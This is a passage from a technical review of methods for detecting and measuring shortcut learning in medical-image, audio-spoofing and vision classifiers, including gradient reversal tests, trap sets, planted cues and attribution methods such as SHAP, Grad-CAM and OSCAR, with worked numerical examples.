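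2. During training, each head sends back a gradient, the set of changes to the shared layers that would reduce its error. Multiply the age head's gradient by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a factor of zero gives an ordinary disease model. A negative factor reverses the gradient, so the shared layers learn to make age harder to predict.
3. Use 25 different factors and five random starting points for each, which gives 125 models.
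4. Freeze each model and train a new linear predictor of age on its embeddings. The predictor's average error in years measures how strongly the model encodes age.
5. Measure how unfair each model is to patients of different ages.
6. Discard models with an AUC below 0.8. Across the rest, calculate the Spearman correlation between age error and unfairness, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

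Brown and colleagues measure unfairness with a quantity called separation. They fit two logistic regressions that predict from a patient's age whether the model flags the disease, one for patients who have it and one for patients who don't. Separation is the average absolute value of the two slopes. If it equals s, ten years of age change the odds of a flag by a factor of about e^(10s), so a separation of 0.01 means the odds change by about 10.5% per decade.

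For effusion, they ran the whole procedure on the original data and on two resampled versions. In the biased version, they dropped many older patients without effusion and younger patients with it.

| Effusion data | Age gap between classes | Mean AUC | Correlation of age error with unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 (p = 0.02) |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 (p < 0.001) |
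| Balanced | Roughly none | 0.883 | 0.116 (p = 0.22) |

The correlation of −0.668 indicates a shortcut. A large age error means that the model encodes little about age, so the negative sign means that models with less age information tended to be fairer. Judging by AUC alone would have favoured the biased data.

When Brown and colleagues varied the gradient in the same way on the balanced data, unfairness showed no trend. This answers much of the possible objection that a reversed gradient also removes signs of disease that correlate with age, making the fairer models simply different or weaker.

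The same experiment shows that an auditor can learn little about how much a model uses age from how well its embeddings predict age. Among models whose embeddings predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data had an average separation of 0.0016, or 1.6% per decade, while those trained on biased data had 0.0384, or 47% per decade.

They also tested whether models that detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert images use the patient's race. The correlation was 0.469, which is positive because they measured encoding by the AUC for predicting race, and this rises when the model encodes more. Removing the shortcut did not visibly worsen detection, since some of the fairer models detected the condition as well as the ordinary one did.

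In a model for skin conditions, shortcutting did not seem to explain the unfairness. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older patients. Yet the correlation was only −0.177 (p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older people or labels of uneven quality. However, the correlation they count as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data is only slightly stronger, at −0.224. With roughly a hundred models in each test, chance could easily produce a difference that small.

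The method detects whether a model has learned a shortcut but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. It also depends on a definition of shortcut learning that suits attributes like age, which may be a real cause of disease. An effect of age counts as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance, and the user decides what "considerably" means.

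### Trap sets for skin lesions

An older approach reverses the cue between training and testing without changing the network. Bissoto and colleagues did this with the skin lesion trap sets they built in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, a follow-up to their 2019 tests with hidden lesions. In those earlier tests, the AUC was still 0.711 when a black box hid the lesion and covered at least 70% of the picture. When they also replaced the surroundings with the average of all training images, the AUC fell to 0.598.

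To find out what in the surroundings mattered, Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven artefacts by hand in 3,466 images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink marks and patches. None correlated strongly with the diagnosis. The networks may have combined several of these weak cues, but the team thought it more likely that they relied on subtler ones, such as differences in equipment that people cannot see.

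*Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* varied how strongly the correlations between artifacts and malignancy were reversed between the training and test sets, from 0 (a random split) to 1 (the strongest reversal). At 1, the correlation between rulers and malignancy was 0.35 in training and −0.34 in testing, but the correlations for patches and gel bubbles kept the same direction in both sets.

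| Training method | Test images | AUC at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unchanged | 0.58 |
| GroupDRO | Unchanged | 0.68 |
| Ordinary | Background replaced by noise | Just over 0.72 |
| GroupDRO | Background replaced by noise | 0.74 |

GroupDRO trains a network to do well on its worst group instead of on average, with a group for each combination of artefacts and diagnosis. This improved results, but the ordinary network improved even more, without retraining, when the researchers cut out the lesion, enlarged it and put random noise behind it. The reversed artefacts had hidden how much the ordinary network had learned about lesions. A low score on a trap set is therefore good evidence that a network relies on the artefacts, but poor evidence that it lacks skill at the task.

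### Marking real or faked speech

Trap sets rearrange cues that are already in the data. Researchers who study detectors of faked speech have instead added cues, so they can choose which class gets a cue, how strong it is, and whether it appears in training, testing or both. *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures* (Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023) uses ordinary changes to a recording as cues: MP3 compression, white noise, a change in loudness, digital silence in the gaps between words, and μ-law coding, an old telephone format. The researchers switch each change on or off separately for real and faked speech in the training set and in the test set.

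*Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiments to more combinations of switches. The table gives equal error rates, meaning the error rate at the threshold where the share of real recordings rejected equals the share of fakes accepted. Guessing gives 50%. Only the fakes carried the cue in training and in the biased test. In the reversed test, the real speech carried it instead. GMM is a classical statistical model, and AASIST is a neural network, trained here with extra distortions to make it more robust.

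| Cue | GMM, biased | GMM, reversed | AASIST, biased | AASIST, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.00% | 97.85% | 0.52% | 36.03% |
| White noise | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.01% | 99.95% |
| Silenced gaps | 0.57% | 90.53% | 0.56% | 27.06% |
| μ-law coding | 0.38% | 82.02% | 1.62% | 1.64% |
| Loudness | 7.83% | 9.00% | 1.32% | 9.88% |

(The 2023 paper also reports on two neural networks, but their error rates are identical to the last digit for every cue, probably because of a copying error.)

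Noise makes speech harder to judge even when it is not a shortcut, so the researchers needed a comparison. When they trained the GMM on clean recordings and added noise to every test recording, its error rate was 52.55%, close to the 50% expected from a detector that simply cannot cope with noise and is guessing. To reach 99.99%, a detector has to rank nearly every recording the wrong way round, which only a learned link between noise and fakery would explain. The comparison is even clearer for AASIST, whose error rate was 14.71% when all test recordings were noisy and 99.95% when the cue was reversed.

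Changing only the test data can also expose a shortcut in the original training data. A GMM trained on the original recordings, with no planted cue, had an error rate of 7.92%. Silencing the gaps in the faked test recordings lowered it to 1.82%, and silencing them in the real ones raised it to 87.18%. The GMM must therefore have learned to associate something like digital silence with fakes. AASIST's error rate barely changed in either case.

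Error rates don't reveal which class's scores moved. Both papers therefore fit a linear model to the scores themselves:

score = μ + d·y + β(real)·Δ(real) + β(fake)·Δ(fake) + error

Here y is 1 for real speech and 0 for fakes, and d is the gap between the two classes when the cue plays no part. Δ(real) is 1 if the test recording differs from the real training speech in whether it carries the cue, and 0 if it doesn't. Δ(fake) makes the same comparison with the faked training speech. The papers set β(fake) to β and β(real) to −β, so the gap between the classes is:

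biased test: d + 2β
reversed test: d − 2β

For the GMM with MP3 compression as the cue, d is 0.287 and β is 0.513, in units of the scores' standard deviation. The gap between real and fake scores is 1.31 in the biased test and −0.74 in the reversed one, where fakes score higher than real speech. For loudness, β is only 0.002 and the gap stays at about 0.8. For the same kind of detector, d varies from 0.12 to 0.81 depending on the cue, so it is not a fixed measure of task skill.

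The model becomes a mixed-effects model when it also lets each speaker and each type of fake shift the scores by a random amount. Sahidullah and colleagues used this version on unaltered recordings, where they could only observe a suspected cue. They calculated how strongly the proportion of silence in a recording, taken alone, suggests real speech, and used that number to predict the detector's score. The number had a much larger effect than background noise did. When the silence suggested real speech more strongly, real recordings scored higher, as a shortcut would predict, but fakes scored lower, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted cues.

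The same analysis works for speaker verification, in which a system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. One system's error rate ranged from 0.11% to 2.63% depending on which pairs the researchers tested. The score rose by 0.171 when both recordings came from the same session, about a third of the 0.534 difference between matching and non-matching speakers. A shared gender or country added only about 0.01.

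### More data or different data?

In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) tested what removes the silence shortcut by training some detectors as usual and others with a set of alterations that included trimming the silence. They then added four seconds of silence to the start of the faked test recordings and measured a detection cost, which weighs the two kinds of error.

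| Training | Cost, unaltered test | Cost, silence added to fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 0.004 | About 0.26 |
| Usual recipe, second collection added | 0.006 | About 0.10 |
| With trimming and other alterations | 0.203 | About 0.30 |

Rubio and colleagues report that detection cost rose more than sixtyfold with the usual recipe and by about half with the trimmed one, and they conclude that trimming frees the detector from the shortcut. The trimmed detector no longer depended much on silence, but in absolute terms it did slightly worse than the usual one even on the altered fakes, and much worse on the original test. Trimming was also only one of several changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

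The added silence may also have removed speech as well as changing a cue. These detectors take in about four seconds of audio. If the software cuts each recording to length after adding the silence, four seconds of silence at the start would push out nearly all the speech. Silence at the end avoids this problem, but it still raised the usual detector's cost to about 0.18, so changing the cue probably does have a sizeable effect.

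Adding the second collection weakened the shortcut but did not remove it. The training part of that collection has the same difference in silence between real and faked speech, so training on more of it does little to make a network learn other cues.

Rubio and colleagues compared how telephone codecs affected detectors trained with the two recipes, to separate a shortcut from a general change in conditions. Codecs affect real and faked speech alike, and they raised both detectors' costs by similar proportions (0.81 and 0.68 for one codec). A failure is better evidence of a shortcut if it occurs only in models able to learn the cue than if it occurs in every model.

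Besides silence, the voice is a possible shortcut. Speech generators often produce a characteristic voice, which a detector can learn to recognise instead of the traces of synthesis. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) tries to suppress information about the voice with the same gradient reversal that shortcut testing uses for age.

### Models that know only one cue

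Researchers can also use retraining to examine a dataset before anyone builds a diagnostic model from it. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues trained networks that could recognise only one cue, which they call shortcut detectives.

Researchers randomly split 46,894 chest X-rays with no disease into two halves. They altered the sharpness of the images in one half and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because every patient was healthy, the network could not use signs of disease to do this. They trained another network in the same way, altering contrast instead of sharpness.

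Each detective then had to pass a test on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a hospital group that had collected positive and negative cases at the same sites over the same months. On the unaltered images, the detective should be unable to separate the two classes, giving an AUC near 0.5. The AUC should be close to 1 with the cue added to the positive images, and close to 0 with it added to the negative images instead. All five network designs the researchers tried scored between 0.47 and 0.56 on the unaltered images, 1.00 with the cue on the positives, and 0.00 with it on the negatives.

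| Dataset | AUC, sharpness detective | AUC, contrast detective |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (Spain) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (several US institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Real against AI-generated X-rays | 0.37 | 0.05 |

In the last row, an AUC of 0.05 indicates as strong a separation as 0.95 would, so contrast distinguishes real from generated images almost perfectly. Values such as 0.45 and 0.56 differ from 0.5 by more than sampling error, but they are no further from it than the detectives' scores on the Henry Ford images. Those images are a valid baseline only if they are free of the cue, which the researchers assumed from how the hospitals had collected them.

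A detective can show that a cue is available without showing that a diagnostic model uses it. To test whether models do, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary COVID-19 classifiers on two of the datasets. The COVIDx classifier had an AUC of 1.00 on held-out COVIDx images and 0.57 to 0.61 on the three hospital datasets. The Henry Ford classifier scored 0.78 on its own images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. These results fit the detectives' findings, though COVIDx may well contain other shortcuts that contributed to the drop. A dataset can also contain shortcuts that the detectives don't test for. The detectives found little in the Spanish images, yet networks that DeGrave and colleagues had trained on X-rays from the same region transferred badly.

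### The price of retraining

Shortcut testing requires training 125 models for one disease and one attribute. Sahidullah and colleagues varied the share of marked test recordings in small steps, but they lacked the computing power to do the same in training, where they marked either all or none of a class. The results also apply to a training procedure rather than a single trained model, and a hospital that has bought a finished model, or built on a large pretrained one, usually cannot retrain it.

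Every method here also requires someone to name the cue beforehand, and relying on such a list is risky. The skin-lesion networks trained to resist seven artefacts improved on outside datasets only where the images contained similar artefacts, and they still did not favour the features that dermatologists use. Naming the cue is not a drawback when testing a detection method, which is why researchers also plant tags in images to check explanations.

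*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) presents software for models that nobody can retrain, which needs only the embeddings. It tests whether the embeddings still differ between groups, such as men and women, after accounting for the diagnosis. The researchers compared 13 methods, including linear probes, clustering and fairness measures, on embeddings from chest X-ray and general image networks.

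| Images and attribute | Methods that detect it | Without three that always do |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, sex | 6–8 of 13 | 3–5 of 10 |
| CheXpert, age or race | 6–7 of 13 | 3–4 of 10 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 5–6 of 13 | 2–3 of 10 |
| Photographs of faces, traits linked to gender | 10 of 13 | 7 of 10 |

Three of the methods gave false positives on random numbers that contained no shortcut, so the right-hand column, which leaves them out, is the fairer count. That count may still be too high, because a fourth method, based on frequencies, also gave false positives every time on random embeddings of 512 numbers, and the real embeddings are often longer. If we leave it out as well, only one method, a form of clustering, detects race in three of the four networks tested on MIMIC-CXR.

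One suggested rule is to require agreement from at least seven of the 12 methods that work on artificial data. This rule produced no false alarms, but it missed the weakest planted shortcut every time. Disagreement between methods can also be informative. Linear probes found sex in most of the X-ray embeddings but never race, so an audit that used only linear probes could conclude that a network contains no information about race when a nonlinear method might recover some.

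Even full agreement would show only that the models encode an attribute such as age. Cajas and colleagues treat a detection as a reason to investigate further. For example, two groups of effusion models encoded age equally well but differed more than twentyfold in how unfairly they treated patients of different ages.

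## Measuring which features a model relies on

Researchers can also start from the prediction rather than the network's embeddings, and divide it among the parts of the input to produce an attribution map. Because the map covers the whole image, they don't need to suspect a cue beforehand, as they do for an editing test or a trap set. Getting from a map of one image to a reliable finding about the model is harder.

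### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. For an image classifier, the players are regions of the image and the winnings are the model's output. Let n be the number of regions and v(S) the output when the model sees only the regions in a set S, which has |S| members. The Shapley value of region i is a sum over every set S that leaves out i:

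φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the regions in S come before region i when all the regions are revealed one by one in random order. The second is the rise in output when region i joins the regions already visible. The Shapley value is therefore the region's average effect over all possible orders.

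Suppose a pneumonia model gives these probabilities for an X-ray with two regions, the lungs and a corner that contains a hospital's tag:

| Visible regions | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Lungs only | 0.30 |
| Tag only | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.80 |

The two features can be added in two orders. The lungs raise the probability by 0.20 if they come first and by 0.10 if they come second, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.15. The tag raises it by 0.60 if it comes first and by 0.50 if it comes second, so its value is 0.55. The two values add up to 0.70, which is the full rise from 0.10 to 0.80. Shapley values always add up to the total change, so we can say that the tag accounts for 79% of the rise.

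An image divided into 196 regions has about 10^59 possible subsets of regions, so SHAP software has to estimate the values from a sample of subsets or use approximations suited to the type of model.

Researchers also have to decide what a hidden region should look like. If they paint it grey, the model may react to the grey itself. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem as "missingness bias". If they fill the region with whatever is likely given the visible regions, a region that the model ignores can get credit. For example, suppose the tag and a dark border always appear together, and the model uses only the tag. When only the border is visible, the filled-in image will also contain the tag, so the border gets the same Shapley value as the tag.

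### Other attribution methods

The simplest map shows the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, which takes a single backward pass through the network to compute. The gradient measures how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, not how much the pixel contributed to it. Once a tag has raised the score to its maximum, small changes to the tag barely change the score, so the tag's gradient is close to zero.

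Gradient maps look noisy. Guided backpropagation (2014) reduces the noise by changing how gradients pass back through each ReLU, a unit that turns negative values into zero. It keeps a gradient only if the unit was active and the gradient is positive. The resulting maps have crisp edges, but they may not accurately show which features the model relies on. Kang and colleagues cite evidence that some attribution methods give plausible-looking maps even for networks with random weights.

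Grad-CAM (2017) uses a network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids. Each grid A(k) shows where in the image one learned feature is active. Its weight w(k) is the average gradient of the class score over that grid, and the map is the weighted sum with negative values set to zero:

map = ReLU( Σ w(k) · A(k) )

In ResNet-50, a common image network, these grids have only 7 × 7 cells for a standard-size image. A Grad-CAM map can therefore highlight the corner that contains a tag but can't trace a thin chest drain.

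LIME (2016) approximates the classifier around one image with a linear model. It divides the image into patches, makes many copies with random patches hidden and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits the linear model to predict the output from which patches are visible, with more weight on copies that resemble the original. A patch's coefficient is its attribution. The attributions vary somewhat with which random copies are drawn. Lundberg and Lee showed that a particular choice of weights turns the same regression into an estimate of Shapley values.

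Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends the output score back through the network one layer at a time, keeping the total roughly constant. Each neuron's share of the score is called its relevance, and LRP divides it among the neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its activation, the inputs receive relevances of 0.75 and 0.25.

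TCAV (2018), short for testing with concept activation vectors, measures a model's sensitivity to a named concept instead of a region of the image. To test for rulers, for example, researchers collect pictures of rulers and random pictures, then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by the network's activations at one layer. The concept activation vector is the direction towards the ruler activations. For each image in a class, such as malignant lesions, researchers check whether a small step in that direction raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of images where the class score rises, which they compare with TCAV scores obtained using sets of random pictures in place of the rulers. The method can test for a cue with no fixed location, such as noise, but someone has to think of the cue and find examples of it. The TCAV score also doesn't distinguish tiny effects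 from large ones.

### Turning a map into a number

If someone has marked the suspected cue, researchers can calculate the attribution share, which is the attribution inside the marked region divided by the attribution in the whole image. The result depends on how they treat negative values. Suppose a classifier has learned that coloured patches mean "benign" and is given an image of a malignant lesion with a patch beside it. The table gives the attributions for its "malignant" score.

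| Part of the image | Share of the area | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 20% | +0.30 |
| Coloured patch | 10% | −0.40 |
| Other skin | 70% | +0.10 |

With absolute values, the patch's share is 0.40 / 0.80, or 50%. With only positive values, which are all Grad-CAM keeps, the patch's share is 0% and the lesion's is 75%, so the classifier looks sound. If the researchers explain the score for "benign" instead, the signs flip and the patch's share of the positive values is 100%. Missing the shortcut in this way is easy on conflicting cases. When the shortcut determined the prediction, researchers can avoid the mistake by explaining the class the model predicted.

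The share of a map's total that falls on a patch has to be compared with the patch's area. If the patch covers 10% of the image, a map with the same value everywhere would give it a 10% share, so a share of 50% is five times what its size would predict. Neither the share nor this comparison shows whether the map is accurate. One way to check that is to plant a cue and see whether the maps highlight it, a property researchers call confounder sensitivity.

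### SpRAy and the horse photographs

Looking at maps one by one is slow, and a striking example may not be typical. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues published spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), an early way to search a whole dataset. They computed an LRP map for every image of a class, shrank the maps to the same small size and used spectral clustering to group similar maps. They then inspected the clusters by eye.

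Their best-known case is a classifier that recognised horses in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. The classifier, an older type of model rather than a deep network, did well on the test set. In one cluster of maps, relevance was concentrated on a photographer's copyright tag near the bottom edge of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag. When the researchers removed it from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture as a horse.

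The clusters suggested that the tag might be a shortcut, and the edits showed that the classifier relied on it. SpRAy only groups similar maps, so a person has to work out whether a cluster reflects a shortcut or something else, such as a different breed of horse or a different camera angle. SpRAy also works best for cues that people can see and that tend to appear in the same place.

### OSCAR

A network can detect a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, even though no tag in the image marks it. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) study such cues by comparing maps from different models. They reason that if a disease model uses sex as a shortcut, it should rank the regions of the image in a somewhat similar order to a model trained to recognise sex. Their method, OSCAR, has six steps.

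1. Take the model under test and train two others. The baseline model learns the same task from data in which the attribute, such as sex, is about equally common in both classes. The attribute model learns to predict the attribute from the same balanced images.
2. Compute an attribution map for each model on every test image.
3. Divide each map into regions, using a grid, the edges in the images or an anatomical atlas. Average the attribution in each region and rank the regions, with 1 for the most important.
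4. For each model, take the median rank of each region over all test images. This list is the model's regional rank profile.
5. Correlate the profiles of the test model and the attribute model after removing what the baseline model's profile can explain.
6. Work out how much each region adds to this correlation and draw the result as a contribution map.

Step 5 is necessary because the models may agree for harmless reasons, for example because all of them ignore the corners of the picture. Achara and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the test model's profile from the baseline's, do the same for the attribute model, and correlate the two sets of residuals. The result is a partial correlation. It can also be calculated from the three ordinary correlations, where T is the test model, A the attribute model and B the baseline:

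partial correlation = (r(TA) − r(TB) · r(AB)) / √( (1 − r(TB)²) · (1 − r(AB)²) )

Suppose the test model's correlation with the baseline, r(TB), is 0.9 and the attribute model's, r(AB), is 0.8. If the test and attribute models' correlation with each other, r(TA), is 0.72, the partial correlation controlling for the baseline is 0, because their shared similarity to the baseline fully accounts for their agreement. If r(TA) is 0.90, the partial correlation is 0.69. The plain correlations, 0.72 and 0.90, would both have looked like evidence of a shortcut.

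Each region's value in the contribution map is the product of its two standardised residuals. These products add up to the partial correlation multiplied by one less than the number of regions, so the map breaks the partial correlation down exactly by region.

They trained the test models on data in which the attribute almost always went with the label.

| Images | Task | Attribute | Training images that break the pattern | Partial correlation |
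|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | Blond hair | Gender | 50 of 10,000 | 0.85–0.97 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Effusion | Sex | 50 of 10,000 | 0.76–0.92 |
| Brain scans (ADNI) | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 29 of 1,347 | 0.89 |

The correlations varied little with the type of region or the random starting point of training. More convincingly, they fell when the researchers added training images that broke the pattern, up to 40% of the total, and accuracy on the worst-performing group rose. For X-rays, the partial correlation fell towards zero. For faces, it became negative, meaning that the test model now relied less on the regions that the gender model relied on most. Achara and colleagues take this as a sign that the cues for gender are localised in a face, such as in its lower half, while the cues for sex are more diffuse in an X-ray, perhaps because breast tissue casts a wide shadow.

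OSCAR also uses its contribution maps to weaken the shortcut regions and strengthen the task regions inside the trained networks. For ResNet-50 on faces, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 21% to 75%. Scrambled versions of the map left it at 21% on average, so the gain depended on where the map placed the regions. On X-rays, the same network improved only from 26% to 30%, and a second network, InceptionV3, got slightly worse. These results are good evidence that OSCAR found the right regions in faces, but little evidence that it did so in X-rays.

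A partial correlation measures how strongly two sets of residuals are related, not how large they are. A test model that differs only slightly from the baseline, but always in the direction of the attribute model, could therefore score close to 1. The p-values are also probably too small. Achara and colleagues calculate them by shuffling the regions, which treats neighbouring regions as unrelated. But neighbouring regions are related, because a Grad-CAM map from ResNet-50 is smoothly interpolated from 49 values and each of their grids has more than 49 cells. Their confidence intervals avoid this problem because they come from resampling the images.

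OSCAR also requires the attribute of every image and enough data to build a balanced training set. Anyone with both could build a balanced test set and measure the drop in accuracy directly, as the researchers did first, but OSCAR also indicates where the cue is.

### Several shortcuts in one dataset

A median over the whole test set can hide a cue that appears in only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) extends the method by calculating the partial correlation separately for each image, which produces two contribution maps per image. The shortcut map shows where the test model agrees with the attribute model beyond what the baseline explains, and the task map shows where it agrees with the baseline beyond what the attribute model explains. The researchers join the two maps and look for recurring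 patterns, either by assigning each image to one cluster (K-means) or by describing it as a mixture of several patterns (non-negative matrix factorisation). They call the results shortcut groups and usually look for eight.

The researchers tested the method on faces, chest X-rays, Waterbirds, tissue slides from five medical centres (Camelyon17) and skin lesions from two collections. In one group of face images, the model misclassified nine of the ten images that best fitted the group's pattern. Of these ten images, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, a combination that was rare in training. This example makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose to display the groups with the most errors. In a fairer test, they used half of the test images to estimate each group's error rate and ranked the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained clearly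 more than a fifth of the errors for every dataset and network.

To check whether the maps marked evidence that the models used, the researchers covered an eighth of each image and measured accuracy again. The table shows some of the results. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across combinations of label and attribute.

| Images and network | Accuracy change, shortcut regions covered | Accuracy change, task regions covered | Accuracy change, random regions covered | Gap before and after covering shortcut regions |
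|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | +1.3 points | −26.5 | −8.7 | 24.2 → 25.9 |
| Chest X-rays, vision transformer | +1.1 | −11.3 | −6.5 | 36.9 → 29.6 |
| Tissue slides, ResNet-50 | −4.1 | −6.2 | −5.9 | 39.8 → 49.5 |
| Tissue slides, vision transformer | −3.5 | −5.1 | −3.6 | 31.6 → 39.5 |

The task maps pass this test. The shortcut maps do less well. Covering a shortcut should narrow the gap, but it did so in only one of these four cases. In Waterbirds, covering an eighth of the image leaves the rest of the water visible. In the tissue slides, the cue is probably the staining or the scanner, which affects the whole image.

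Adjusting features inside the networks worked better. After five rounds of weakening shortcut regions, the first of which also strengthened task regions, the gap for vision transformers shrank by 6.5 to 20.3 points on all five datasets. Scrambled maps did not help in this way, but they were used only to weaken regions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location.

Achara and colleagues warn against reading a shortcut map as causal evidence. A region scores positively if the test and attribute models both rank it higher than the baseline predicts, or if both rank it lower. Some bright regions on the map may therefore be ones that both models give little weight to.

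### Scoring single neurons

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, calculate an attribution share for each neuron in a network's second-to-last layer. They compute a Grad-CAM map for the neuron, keep only the areas above a threshold and measure how much of what remains lies inside a mask of the shortcut. The neuron spurious score averages this over N images:

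score of neuron i = (1/N) · Σ over images of (highlighted area inside the mask / whole highlighted area)

A score below 0.2 counts as low and one above 0.7 as high. In a ResNet-18 trained on skin lesions, where only benign lesions had a coloured patch, neurons' scores over 50 images ranged from 0 to 0.8. High-scoring neurons consistently highlighted the patch and low-scoring ones the lesion, while those in between highlighted either one, depending on the image.

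Switching off the high-scoring neurons raised accuracy on malignant lesions with an inserted patch only from 37% to 40%, although it should have removed the shortcut if those neurons carried it. Le and colleagues then compared two other repairs: deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on data with balanced groups, and PruSC, which removes connections throughout the network.

| Network and repair, skin lesions | Accuracy, worst group | Average neuron score |
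|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, none | 37% | 0.40 |
| ResNet-18, last layer retrained | 71% | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, connections removed | 73% | 0.18 |
| Vision transformer, none | 16% | 0.23 |
| Vision transformer, last layer retrained | 76% | 0.26 |

Retraining the last layer nearly doubled ResNet-18's accuracy on the worst group without changing its average neuron score. The neurons still responded to the patch, but the last layer used them differently. The neuron score therefore measures what a network encodes, and it can stay the same even when reliance on the patch falls sharply. The score is also a poor way to compare architectures. The unrepaired vision transformer scored much lower than ResNet-18 because its neurons' maps were more spread out, yet it was far less accurate on the worst group.

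The score also depends on the size of the mask. If the background fills 70% of a bird photograph, a neuron that highlights areas at random will score about 0.7. A fixed cutoff is therefore easier to reach by chance for backgrounds than for small patches.

Le and colleagues also tried to remove the part of ResNet-18 that encoded patches. The network then performed about equally well with and without a patch, but its accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%. Some of the connections that encoded patches had evidently also helped it recognise cancer.

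### Removing tokens from a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that it processes together with the others. Because it can work with any number of tokens, researchers can delete one without putting anything in its place. Kang and colleagues use this to avoid missingness bias. They delete each of an image's 196 tokens in turn and measure the token's influence as the drop in the model's confidence in the correct class.

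They then compare tokens inside and outside a box that people have drawn around the object:

average index = mean influence outside the box / mean influence inside it

maximum index = highest influence outside the box / highest influence inside it

A value above 1 means that the surroundings matter more than the object. The two indices can fall on opposite sides of 1. Suppose four tokens inside the box have influences of 0.10, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. Outside, a watermark has 0.16 and the other 191 tokens have 0.001 each. The average index is only 0.05, but the maximum index is 1.6. The maximum index is therefore better at finding small, strong cues, and Kang and colleagues found watermarks with it.

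They compared three vision transformers with the same design on photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. One had learned from labels, and the other two, DINO and MAE, had first learned without them. DINO had learned by matching the output of a teacher network, and MAE by reconstructing hidden parts of images. They left out 11,221 photographs in which the box covered nearly the whole image. The table gives the mean indices.

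| Training | Maximum index, all three models correct | Maximum index, at least one wrong | Average index, all three models correct | Average index, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

On images that all three classified correctly, DINO relied least on the surroundings. The comparison is fair because the images and the design were the same for all three.

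Kang and colleagues also conclude that models tend to rely more on the surroundings when they make mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. For two of the three models, the average index was lower on the misclassified images, and so was the maximum index whenever the object covered more than 80 tokens. The overall rise in the maximum index comes from images with smaller objects.

Small objects tend to raise the maximum index whatever the model does. If a box holds three tokens and 193 lie outside, the highest value among the 193 will usually exceed the highest among the three by chance alone. Among correctly classified images, the classes with the highest indices were the space bar, the hockey puck and the ping-pong ball. Kang and colleagues attribute high values partly to tiny objects, inaccurate boxes and things that appear alongside the object, such as the players in sports photographs. They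 therefore treat the index as a measure of reliance on whatever lies outside the box, which is not necessarily a shortcut.

Deleting one token at a time can also miss a cue that many tokens share. In the SHAP example, suppose that the lungs alone, the tag alone and both together all gave a probability of 0.80. Removing either would leave the probability unchanged, so both would have an influence of zero, although each would have a Shapley value of 0.35. The method could miss water behind a bird in the same way, because deleting one water token leaves the others in place. A low index is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the background.

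### Two networks that read diffraction patterns

Attribution maps are most useful when someone has to choose between two models with similar scores. Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published such a case in *Communications Materials* in October 2026. Their networks used X-ray diffraction patterns of a titanium alloy, Ti–6Al–4V, to estimate how much of each of its two crystal structures, alpha and beta, the metal contained. The networks predicted an amount instead of a class, but a shortcut can work in the same way.

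X-rays that bounce off regularly spaced layers of atoms reinforce each other in certain directions and leave bright spots called Bragg reflections. The positions of the spots depend on the crystal structure, and their brightness depends on how much of the crystal is present. A sound model should use these spots.

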